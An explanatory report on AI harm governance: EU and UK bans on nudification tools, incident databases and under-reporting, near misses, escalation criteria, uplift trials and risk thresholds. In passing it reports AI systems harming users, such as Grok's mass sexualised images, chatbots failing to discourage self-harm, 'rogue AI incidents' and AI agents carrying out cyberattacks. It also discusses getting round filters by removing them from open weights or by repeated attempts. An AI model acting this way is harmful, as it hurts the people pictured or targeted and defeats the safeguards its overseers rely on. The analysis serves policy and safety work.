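Possessing a nudification tool is not an offence under this section, so the woman's neighbour can keep the app on his phone. If he used it to make a sexual picture of her without her consent, he would commit a different offence, which took effect in February 2026. Parliament had some reason to treat nudification tools differently from tools for making child abuse images. Adults, unlike children, can consent to sexual pictures of themselves, so a tool for making such pictures of adults may have a lawful use.

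If the woman objects to her neighbour's power over her, a ban on supply may still help. Many nudify apps run on the supplier's computers, so they stop working everywhere if the supplier shuts down. But if the neighbour has downloaded a complete model, he will still have it after the supplier is imprisoned.

People who make or supply these tools have a defence if they can prove they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent anyone from using them without the consent of the person in the picture. So safeguards matter in British law, but only after the prosecutor has shown what the tool was for. Section 72 has no such defence, presumably because no safeguard could make a tool for child abuse images acceptable.

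### The EU ban

EU law depends less on a tool's purpose. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds two bans to the EU's AI Act, and they have applied since 2 December 2026. Nobody may place a banned system on the EU market, put it into service or use it. Article 5(1)(ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Article 5(1)(bb) covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material.

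Taken alone, these words might seem to ban almost every good image model. Article 5(1a) narrows them considerably. A provider, such as a company that develops a system and offers it to the public, breaks the ban only if one of two things is true:

1. The system's intended purpose is to make the forbidden material.
2. The forbidden material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system, users can get it without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this reliably and to correct misuse.

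A deployer, meaning someone who uses the system in their work, breaks the ban only by using it for the purpose of making such material. A graphic designer who uses a badly protected image tool for book covers does not break it. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional activities, so the case of a student who makes such a picture of a classmate at home falls under national criminal law.

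The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, notes that the higher figure applies, which is €700 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. But under the AI Act, small and medium-sized firms face the lower figure. A nudify app with an annual turnover of €1 million would risk a fine of at most €70,000, which its owner might treat as a business expense. The authorities can also order a banned system off the market, which would probably worry the owner more.

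According to recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the EU law, the ban isn't meant to stop companies from giving their systems the ability to make or alter images. A company can therefore build a model that could undress anyone in an image and study it on its own computers. But it breaks the ban if it offers the model to the public without adequate safeguards, even if no customer misuses it.

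For general tools, the wrong is making them available without safeguards. This fits the view that a company can wrong people by exposing them to a risk it can't justify, even if no harm results. A provider that has good safeguards and corrects failures promptly also hasn't broken the ban just because one determined user got a picture out of its tool, even though the person in the picture has been seriously harmed.

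This also means an authority doesn't have to wait for a victim. Its staff could upload photographs of themselves and test whether the tool undresses them without checking for consent. Testing a tool for child abuse images is harder, but recital 13 allows for it where national law permits.

Under British law, making a nudification tool can be a crime even if its maker never gives anyone access to it, whereas the EU ban covers a tool only once someone has put it on the market or into service.

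### Three tools under both laws

The two approaches lead to the same result for a dedicated app, but can lead to different results when a tool has many uses or a user changes it.

| | EU ban | UK nudification offence | UK offence on tools for child abuse images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated nudify app | Covers the provider | Covers the maker and supplier | Covers it only if someone made or adapted it for images of children |
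| General image model with weak filters | Covers the provider until the safeguards are adequate | Probably doesn't cover the company | Probably doesn't cover the company |
| Open weights that a user retrains for forbidden images | Probably doesn't cover the original developer | Covers the user, but probably not the developer | Covers a user who retrains the model for images of children, even if he only keeps it |

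The maker of a nudify app might say it is only for pictures of the user or a willing partner. Under recital 12, a system intended for intimate pictures should come with a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person pictured. In Britain, the maker would have to prove that they took all reasonable steps. A checkbox for users to confirm they have permission would probably not be enough in either place, since someone making a picture without consent could simply tick it.

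If a general image model mostly makes logos and holiday cards, few people would say that the company supplies it for use as a generator of intimate pictures. The company would then be innocent in Britain without having to show that it took any steps. It might be at greater legal risk if it advertised a special mode for sexual pictures. No court seems to have decided yet how much of a tool's use or advertising has to be sexual before a reasonable person would conclude that it is supplied for that purpose.

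The EU ban covers such a model much more clearly, because the company can foresee the misuse and could have added better filters. This combination made Grok so harmful. But the ban might not cover much of what Grok did, because Recital 12 leaves out realistic pictures of partly undressed people if they show neither intimate parts nor sexually explicit activity. An ordinary bikini picture would usually be legal under the ban, however humiliating it was for the woman in it. English law goes somewhat further, since it generally counts parts of the body covered only by underwear as exposed.

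Open weights are the hardest case. Suppose a developer trains an image model without any sexual pictures, adds filters and publishes the weights. A user then removes the filters and trains the model further on pornography until it can produce explicit pictures of anyone. The original developer can argue that this took "significant technical modification". That is plausible if the user needed weeks of work and his own collection of pictures, but less plausible if he downloaded a small file that someone else had prepared and installed it in five minutes. The text is unclear on whether the modification has to be difficult, or whether a large change to the model is significant even if it is easy to make.

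The developer might also argue that it supplied only a model, not an AI system. Under the AI Act, a model generally needs further components, such as an interface, to become a system. But anyone who puts the weights into a product and offers it to the public is a provider and has to meet the same standard as any other provider.

British law deals with the user more directly. A user who adapts the model to make fake intimate pictures of adults has probably committed the nudification offence, even if he never shares the adapted model. If he adapts it to make child abuse images, he will also be guilty of possessing the adapted model once section 72 is in force, as will anyone else who knowingly keeps a copy. These offences don't make the original developer responsible for publishing a model that was easy to adapt.

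### How good do the safeguards have to be?

Providers may find it hard to know whether they are obeying the EU ban, because that depends largely on what "reasonable", "adequate" and "reliably" mean. Recital 12 gives examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output, detecting abuse and responding to reports. Cleaning the data is slightly different from the others, because a model that has learned nothing about naked bodies may lack the capability.

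The recital also counts safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the forbidden images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. Sufficient reduction sounds easier to achieve than the standard in Article 5(1a) itself, which is reliable prevention.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a filter blocks 99% of forbidden requests. If people make a million such requests a year, 10,000 will succeed. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, a user who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one picture (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). It is hard to say whether this outcome is "reproducible" or whether the provider has reliably prevented it. Limiting repeated attempts might do more good than slightly improving the filter.

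The state of the art isn't a fixed standard either. If most companies have poor filters, a company with equally poor ones might claim to meet the standard, although it would still have to show that its filters work. If one company invents a much better filter, the others may have to adopt it, and small companies may not be able to afford it.

There is a good argument for leaving the words vague, because a law that named particular filters would soon be out of date, and providers could install them without caring whether they worked. Courts already apply words like "reasonable" to drivers and doctors, who can look to many decided cases, but there are none yet on this ban to guide providers. The European Commission published only draft guidelines, on the day the ban took effect, and is taking comments on them until 8 January 2027.

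### A late addition to a different law

Some of this vagueness may come from haste. The Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify the EU's AI rules, originally contained no ban on nudification tools. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, added one after the Grok scandal. The EU's data protection authorities had already given their formal opinion on 20 January, so it could not cover the final wording. Civil-society groups had also criticised the Commission for proposing the package without a full impact assessment.

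The same law postpones the AI Act's main rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027 or August 2028. Politicians who opposed the delay couldn't vote against it without also voting against a ban on nudification apps. Bundling the two is open to fair criticism, but that doesn't show that the ban is bad. These tools were harming women every week, and a separate law would probably have taken much longer.

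Britain's two new offences were planned before the Grok scandal, so not all of the legislation was a reaction to it. The British text is clearer about tools with an obvious purpose, partly because it leaves the harder question of general-purpose tools mostly to other laws.

### Gateways and app stores

Researchers who study deepfakes of politicians think the EU ban covers too little. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to deepfake pornography, including 46 women, about one in six of the women in Parliament. But they found manipulated sexual pictures still online for only eight. They put 22 members in another category, for the gateways mentioned earlier, which link to nudify apps.

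The figure of one in six therefore includes women of whom the researchers saw no fake pictures. For some, a page offered the means to make one, and the names of others remained in search results although the pictures may never have existed. The eight are better evidence of how much abuse has happened, but the gateways also matter for judging how easily a stranger could target a member of parliament.

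A gateway's owner may not be a provider under the EU ban, because the page only links to a tool. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover gateways and the misuse of open-weight models. The British offence might already cover some gateways, since it includes services that "facilitate" creating fake intimate pictures, although a court could decide that a link isn't enough.

They also want app stores, payment companies and web hosts to be required to check whom they serve. This could work better than pursuing each app, because many belong to small companies outside Europe that can reopen under a new name. The EU has begun to move in this direction using its existing law on online platforms. On the first day of the ban, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudify apps from spreading through their services.

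## What does a record with few incidents show?

Suppose a company has offered a general-purpose model to the public for two years, and nobody has recorded a catastrophic attack that used it. The company may cite this as evidence that the model is safe. The strength of that evidence depends on whether anyone would have recorded an attack and how many attacks we should have expected if the model were dangerous.

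### How an event gets into a database

The AI Incident Database depends on people who send in reports, mostly news articles, which human editors sort into incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* reports that the database had received 5,866 submissions by May 2026, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit whatever they read. The database held 1,460 incidents at that point. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 148 new incidents from May to July, and by late September the database's numbering had reached 1,697.

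The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is much larger because it is automated. Software groups news articles about the same event, and language models classify the event as an incident, a hazard or neither. The monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in May, and the combined total was about 19,051 by mid-November.

Some of these are duplicates, since articles about the same event can be counted separately if they appear more than four days apart. The monitor also includes a wide range of events. Its hazards in November included United Nations talks on autonomous weapons and a military robot company that had lent its chief executive $4.6 million to buy a home. One incident was an attempted fraud in Greece, in which a mother saw through an AI imitation of her daughter's voice and locked the swindler in a room. Nobody lost any money, so this was arguably a near miss.

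Entries also differ enormously in scale. The AI Incident Database has one entry for the large number of sexualised pictures Grok generated, and another for a single Australian patient whose AI-written medical notes falsely said she used psychedelic mushrooms. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* helps by rating the severity of each entry, but it doesn't capture harms that build up over many events.

Many incidents never reach a database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and pass it to someone who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report and accept it. If 70% of incidents got through each of these six stages, 12% would end up in the database (0.7⁶). Dramatic events in English-speaking countries have a good chance of being included, but if a credit-scoring model in another country quietly penalises people in certain postcodes, probably nobody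 will report it.

Even a widely known crime can take years to appear as an AI incident. In October 2024 a man in Zürich stabbed three five-year-old boys. His use of ChatGPT in planning the attack became public only with the indictment in September 2026. The database's entry cites a report from that month.

The gap between recorded and actual incidents can be very large when the harm happens in private conversations. A search of the AI Incident Database for chatbots that encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, found 12 matching entries for 2025. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* estimates from OpenAI's figures that this happened in about 4 million conversations with American users that year, up from 2.4 million in 2024. But relevant conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went wrong fell from 60% to 33%. These estimates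 are rough, since they assume that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT. They still show that a rising count of incidents doesn't necessarily mean a technology is becoming more dangerous to each user.

Developers can see much that journalists can't, but they also miss things. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two new incidents "critical" but didn't discover or disclose them until months after they happened. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, cites an Axios report of tens of thousands of incidents involving AI agents, most of them not known to have caused real-world harm. The AI Incident Database has far fewer entries.

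Public attention distorts the counts too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that people report more incidents when AI is in the news, but each incident may get less coverage as AI becomes routine. The paper suggests that under-reporting is probably a much larger problem.

### What companies tell investors

Companies' own disclosures might fill some of the gaps. *Whose Risks Count?*, the November 2026 study mentioned earlier, tested this with American securities filings, in which companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues collected 9,001 incidents from three databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. Language models sorted both the incidents and the filings into the same 24 types of risk, and human coders checked samples. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after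 the incident.

In half of these cases (950), the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. It disclosed the risk both times in 44.5% of cases, and only in the next filing in 5.2%. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

The results depend heavily on who is harmed. The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. This is roughly what we should expect from documents written for investors, so an omission doesn't show that a company broke the law. Disclosure has also improved. The share of incidents whose type of risk the filings never mentioned fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

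The matching was generous, because a company got credit for mentioning the right type of risk even if it said nothing about the incident. However, the study leaves out private companies such as OpenAI.

The researchers could not identify the company behind the system in 1,706 of the full collection's 3,828 incidents of misuse and other malicious acts. This figure matters more for judging a particular tool. A woman who finds a fake picture of herself often can't tell which tool made it, so the tool's maker may have a clean record only because nobody can trace the picture.

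### How much can a quiet record rule out?

Suppose for now that somebody records every catastrophe. If the probability of one is p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the probability of none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a completely quiet record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

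For example, 1,000 system-months without a catastrophe are compatible with a catastrophe rate as high as about 0.3% per system per month. If the record came from 100 systems running for ten months, that rate would mean a catastrophe among them every three or four months on average. We would need about 3,000 system-years without a catastrophe to lower the bound to the 1-in-1,000 annual chance that we invented for the general model.

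Suppose people detect only one catastrophe in five. The chance that a trial adds one to the record is then p/5, so the bound becomes 15/n, or 1.5% a month. One in five is probably too pessimistic for an attack that kills thousands of people, because everyone would notice it. But they might not notice the part that AI played, as the stabbing in Zürich suggests.

The trials are rarely independent either. If 100 companies use the same model with the same filter, one new way around the filter makes all of them vulnerable at once. A thousand system-months from these companies therefore provide less evidence than a thousand from unrelated systems.

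### Disasters, stronger models and safeguards

Most of the expected harm may come from events too rare to appear in the record. In the invented figures from earlier, the general model's expected harm from a catastrophic attack is 20,000 units a year. If the model also causes 1,000 units of harm a year in small incidents, a developer who prevented all of them would remove less than 5% of the total expected harm.

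A record made with weaker models may also say little about stronger ones. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tracker, lists 27 cyberattacks from 2024 in which the attackers used AI or probably did. In none of them did the AI reportedly carry out part of the attack itself, rather than just assisting a person. Applying the rule of three to these 27 attacks, we would have put the true share below about 11%. It was 13 of 80 attacks (16%) in 2025 and 79 of 177 (45%) in 2026 up to 17 November. The calculation may have been perfectly correct about 2024, but it couldn't tell us what later models would do. (The tracker counts only published reports, so some of the increase may come from better detection.)

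Safeguards may also be the reason that nothing happened. If they stop 99 attacks in 100, a record showing a rate of at most 0.3% a month with safeguards is consistent with a rate of about 30% without them. A company therefore can't cite years without incidents as a reason to remove its filters, and the record doesn't apply to a copy of the model whose safeguards somebody has removed.

### What can incident records tell us that tests can't?

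Capability tests usually check for dangers that somebody has already thought of. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) draws on the documentation of nearly 460,000 AI models to compare the risks that developers described with those in academic frameworks and in 869 recorded incidents. Developers concentrated on technical problems such as bias, while researchers wrote more about governance and society. Both groups paid little attention to malicious use and misinformation, which made up the largest share of the incidents. Rao and colleagues think these harms received little attention because they depend on how people behave, which is hard to predict.

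*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) found a similar gap in a widely used security test for AI agents. The registry sorts agent failures by twelve "surfaces", roughly the parts of a deployment where things go wrong. All 1,054 of the test's cases fall under three of them. The test may still be a good measure of what it covers.

Records also include systems that nobody would think of testing for dangerous capabilities. Hoffmann found that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly related to how capable a model is, and that many incidents involve simple, single-purpose systems. Two recent entries in the AI Incident Database are about American police officers who used licence-plate readers to track women they were involved with. The readers worked as intended, and better testing would not have revealed the problem.

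We can also learn from the same entries who gets hurt, and by whom. A test can show that an image tool undresses people in photographs, but not that its users will choose classmates and colleagues. A case added to the database in September involves a Florida man accused of using such tools to make and distribute sexual pictures of a former neighbour. But records usually contain someone else's account of the victim. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, found none with a child's own account on record.

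Finally, records can show that feared misuse is rare. A test may establish that a model could help thousands of people plan an attack, but not how many of them want to. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, chose ten incidents to cover the main dangers of advanced AI. Their only case about chemical or biological weapons was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin. The authorities had stopped it, and nobody had confirmed that AI played any part. This suggests that clear cases were scarce by April 2026, although governments may keep such cases secret.

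### When should a quiet record reassure us?

A sceptic about AI risk could argue that experts predicted disaster if the public got hold of a tool, and that the disaster hasn't happened even though hundreds of millions of people have now used it for years, including plenty who are angry, reckless or cruel. On this view, if we would have raised our estimate of the danger after an attack, we should lower it when no attack comes.

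A record with no catastrophes is evidence that catastrophes are rare, but it is weaker evidence if people would have missed some of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that we begin undecided between a pessimist, who expects one catastrophe in every 500 system-months, and an optimist, who expects one in every 100,000. Then 1,000 system-months pass with no recorded catastrophe. If people would have detected every catastrophe, the probability of such a record is about e⁻², or 14%, on the pessimist's view and 99% on the optimist's, so our confidence in the pessimist should fall from 50% to 12%. If people would have detected only one catastrophe in five, it should fall only to 40%.

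The sceptic's argument is therefore strongest when any harm would be obvious and many people with a motive have had real access and enough time to act. The model and its safeguards must also be similar to those we are now worried about. An image tool could meet these conditions quite easily, because misusing one takes only a photograph and a minute. If a tool had been available to every teenager in a country for a year and careful surveys found no victims, we should conclude that it was much less dangerous than people feared, but surveys of existing tools have found a great many victims.

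The argument is weaker for the general model. An attack might take years to prepare, while developers replace their models every few months. Few people have both the motive and the laboratory, so ordinary use by hundreds of millions of others is little evidence of what those few could do. A record with few incidents is evidence against the view that any angry person with a chatbot will soon cause a catastrophe, but it is much weaker evidence against a small chance that a trained group will cause one with next year's model.

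To use the record properly, we also need to know how much people use the tool and how long reports take to arrive. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) borrows methods from epidemiology. It divides incidents by a measure of use, adjusts for changes in public attention using Google search data, and estimates how many recent events nobody has reported yet. Without that estimate, the most recent months will nearly always look safer than they were.

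### Learning from near misses

When catastrophes are too rare to count, we can sometimes count the events that almost became catastrophes. Suppose a developer's last safeguard stops 200 serious attempts a year that got past every earlier one. If tests show that the last safeguard fails about once in 1,000 attempts, the developer should expect about 0.2 successful attempts a year, or one every five years. The developer can make this estimate long before any attempt succeeds, while the record of incidents is still empty.

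The estimate is only as accurate as the failure rate, and real attackers may be more inventive than testers. A rise in near misses could mean either that the developer is facing more attackers or that it has got better at spotting them. A developer that reports 200 near misses could easily look worse than a rival that doesn't check for them.

Gomez and colleagues point out that AI developers can often see a danger before anyone else but have the least incentive to report it. Aviation deals with underreporting partly by investigating near misses without assigning blame, so that people lose less by reporting them.

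### When should one country warn the others?

Gomez and colleagues propose rules for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. Eight criteria determine whether to escalate an incident, alert other countries to it, or discard it.

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Is it within scope? Some laws exclude military uses, for example.
3. Did AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone steal a model's weights, or did the developer lose control? If so, escalate at once, without waiting for anyone to be hurt.
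4. Does it share a cause with other incidents? If so, judge them together.
5. Is the harm at level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require several countries to work together?
7. Will permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries? If so, send an alert.

Gomez and colleagues tried these rules on their ten incidents. They escalated five, sent alerts about two and discarded three. The rules worked well on a state-sponsored hacking campaign with a clear sequence of events. The near-miss criterion also produced an alert about Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, although little harm had occurred. Security researchers had gotten into its exposed database in less than three minutes and obtained about 1.5 million access tokens.

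The rules worked less well for harms made up of many small ones. Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour at its peak, but no single image would count as an international emergency. OpenAI has disclosed that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show signs linked to psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Judging such events together helped, and both cases were among the five escalated. But when Gomez and colleagues applied the scale's quantified descriptions, both cases scored 3 in several categories of harm and neither reached level 4 in any. The rules had no way to combine the scores, so the escalations seem to have depended partly on the assessors' judgement that these cases were obviously serious.

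The exclusion of the ricin plot is more worrying. The near-miss criterion comes last, so a foiled attack can be excluded at the first step just because nobody yet knows whether AI was involved. It would probably be better to keep such a case open until investigators find out. The rules also excluded a case in which OpenAI allegedly failed to alert the authorities about the violent conversations of a user who later carried out a school shooting. That exclusion is easier to defend, since the AI system was a possible source of warning rather than a cause.

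Ten incidents are too few to tell us how often the rules would fail, and other assessors might have scored them differently. Better reporting by developers would still miss some incidents. Gomez and Machado note in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that intelligence agencies and journalists discovered some state-run influence campaigns that had left no sign in any developer's systems.

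The hardest cases are harms that have no beginning or end. If chatbots harm some users in every country every week, the criteria about borders are always met, and the rules would trigger an alert either constantly or never. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect a certain amount of fraud and escalate when losses exceed a set limit. AI developers would all have to measure the same harms in the same way, and keep measuring them. Somebody would also have to decide how much harm is tolerable, because alerts triggered only by sudden changes would miss a steady level of harm, such as half a million people in distress every week.

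## How is a capability turned into an estimate of harm?

A company deciding whether to release a new model has no incident record for it, only test results. To estimate the model's likely harm from these results, risk analysts compare a world with the model to one without it.

### Comparing two worlds

The estimate starts with a scenario, which says who the attackers are and what they are trying to do. Someone running a phone scam and a trained group planning a mass killing need separate estimates. For each scenario, we estimate how much harm the attackers would do without AI, and then how AI changes the number of attempts, their chance of success and the damage each success does. Finally, we subtract what safeguards prevent:

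Added expected harm = (1 − s) × (N₁p₁h₁ − N₀p₀h₀)

Here N is the number of attempts a year, p is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average loss from a successful attempt. The subscript 0 stands for the world without the model, and 1 for the world with the model but no safeguards. Safeguards prevent a share s of the added harm.

The invented figure of 20,000 units a year for the general model could come from a calculation like this. Without AI, five groups a year attempt a catastrophic attack, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of success, and a successful attack causes 20 million units of harm. The expected harm is 5 × 0.0001 × 20 million = 10,000 units a year. With the unprotected model, ten groups a year try, each with a 2.5-in-10,000 chance, so the expected harm rises to 50,000 units. The model therefore adds 40,000 units, and safeguards prevent half of that, leaving 20,000.

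Nobody would know these inputs precisely, so it helps to vary one at a time and keep the others fixed.

| Input varied | Range | Added expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year with AI | 6 to 20 | 10,000 to 45,000 |
| Chance of success with AI | 1 to 10 in 10,000 | 5,000 to 95,000 |
| Loss per success with AI | 10 to 40 million | 7,500 to 45,000 |
| Share of added harm that safeguards prevent | 90% to 10% | 4,000 to 36,000 |

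The chance of success matters most here, but only because its range is the widest. The formula multiplies attempts, success and loss, so doubling any of them has the same effect, and the input we know least about usually matters most. Varying one input at a time also doesn't show how errors combine. If attempts and success are both at the top of their ranges, the added harm is 195,000 units, almost ten times the central estimate.

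A capability test mainly provides evidence about the chance that an attempt will succeed. It doesn't directly measure how many people will try, which depends on their motives as well as their abilities.

### What trials with participants have found

Researchers can study how much AI improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task by giving some people an AI model and others only the internet, then comparing how well they do. They call the difference uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a primary term because it doesn't specify what a study measured or how. That concern is fair, since the two largest recent studies in biology measured different things and got very different results.

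The 153-person laboratory trial mentioned earlier is the best evidence about hands-on tasks. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 77 novices to use leading models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet-only group (6.6%) completed the core series of tasks. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but this difference could fairly easily have been chance (P = 0.059).

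So few people finished that the trial could have missed a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. In an unplanned analysis, they pooled the results for all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, runs from a modest disadvantage to a large benefit. If AI gave a gain of 1.4 at each of five stages, the combined gain could be more than fivefold (1.4⁵ ≈ 5.4), although the same analysis put the gain for the core series at only about 1.3.

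AI helped much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult biology problems to 57 novices, who had up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Those with AI answered about 17% correctly, compared with 5% for those with only the internet, so their accuracy was a little over three times as high. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

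Novices with AI scored higher than experts without it on three of the four tests that both groups took. But on one set of long tasks, novices with AI did no better than novices without it. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given everyone the most useful scientific paper, so there was less for AI to find.

Controlled trials of novices carrying out cyberattacks seem to be much rarer. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compares one beginner who used an AI tool with 29 people who had entered the same hacking competition a year earlier. Because only one person used the tool, we can't tell how much of the result was due to AI and how much to the person.

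### Why scores, trials and real misuse differ

A model can be able to produce a correct answer even when a user can't get it or recognise it. Zhang and colleagues found that models often scored higher alone than novices did with the models' help. Most test questions are written by experts, who know which details matter. A novice may leave out an important one and then be unable to tell that the reply is wrong.

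Many people concluded from the laboratory trial that novices are held back by a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes from doing experiments. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which is some evidence for this. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so the trial is weaker evidence about them than it first appears. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also warn against relying on novices' inexperience for security, because they think the simplest kinds of biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills.

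Trials also differ from real misuse in ways that can make the estimate too high or too low. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find or build, and turned off the models' safety filters. But the participants, mostly undergraduates, worked alone for four hours a day and had to stop after eight weeks, whereas a determined group could divide the work and take years.

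A trial measures the average benefit of AI, so it can miss the few unusual people who may pose the danger. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, suggests including at least 100 people in the AI group to detect a success that happens about 1% of the time. At that rate, even Hong and colleagues' AI group of 77 would have had a 46% chance of containing no one who succeeded (0.99⁷⁷).

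The people who misuse a model may not be novices. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September. The users were scientists, and their work with the Claude chatbot might have helped someone make biological weapons. A trial with undergraduates provides little evidence of how much a model helps scientists like these.

Even a precise measure of uplift would not translate directly into an estimate of harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future version of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double. For example, this would make sense if novices initially accounted for a quarter of the risk and AI didn't help anyone else (0.75 + 0.25 × 5 = 2).

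### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Once we have an estimate of harm, we still need to decide how much is too much. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish two kinds of limit. A risk threshold limits the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. For instance, it might prohibit a model from raising the probability of a certain amount of economic damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. A capability threshold triggers extra safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of ability, which is one input to the estimate in the formula above.

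Other industries already use risk thresholds. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle because harm is what we care about. A company that sets one in advance will also find it harder to persuade itself later that whatever risk its new model poses is acceptable. But estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable, and a company that has to stay below a threshold has an incentive to produce a low estimate. In the invented example, it could get an estimate anywhere from 5,000 to 95,000 units, depending on which chance of success it chose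 from the plausible range.

They therefore recommend, as a compromise, that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. They add that regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### A common threshold for cyberattacks

Anterola, Ball and colleagues tried to put this into practice in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026). The leading companies' capability thresholds differ so much that outsiders can't easily compare them, and a company with strict limits may feel pressure to match a rival with lax ones. Anterola and colleagues wanted a common minimum that anyone could check and that companies could exceed.

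Their model of cyberattacks starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten kinds of attack. For example, they estimate that large organisations face 50,000 attempted ransomware attacks a year, half of which succeed and cost $4 million each, or $100 billion altogether. They assume that the public release of a leading model would increase attempts by 10%, and that 60% of the extra attempts would succeed. The added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion a year. For all ten kinds of attack, the added harm comes to $67.9 billion a year.

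The 60% comes from a test in which a model must carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, completed the whole attack in six attempts out of ten. Real companies may be harder to attack than a simulated one. When Anterola and colleagues instead multiplied together estimates for each stage of such an attack, they got a success rate of 8.4%. They say they can't yet explain the difference.

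Most of the other inputs are the researchers' own assumptions, as they acknowledge, and some of them greatly affect the result. The calculation counts only the extra attempts. If AI gave existing criminals the same improved success rates, the total would be about $164 billion. But the model also leaves out how AI can help defenders find and fix weaknesses before anyone exploits them.

About $50 billion of the $67.9 billion comes from common crimes such as phishing and simple malware. That amount would remain in the total even if the model had failed every attempt at the simulated attack, so the model's score on that test accounts for only about a quarter of the estimate.

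Anterola and colleagues then ask how the harm would change if the company restricted access.

| Who can use the model | Estimated added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, with downloadable weights | $135.8 billion |
| The public, through the company's service | $67.9 billion |
| The public, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| The company's own staff only | Under $0.01 billion |

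They compare these figures with $1 billion, the amount of property damage that counts as a catastrophe under California's SB 53. Safeguards would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access (1/67.9) to get below that threshold. The figures for each kind of access are also assumptions, so they show how well vetting would have to work without measuring how well it works now.

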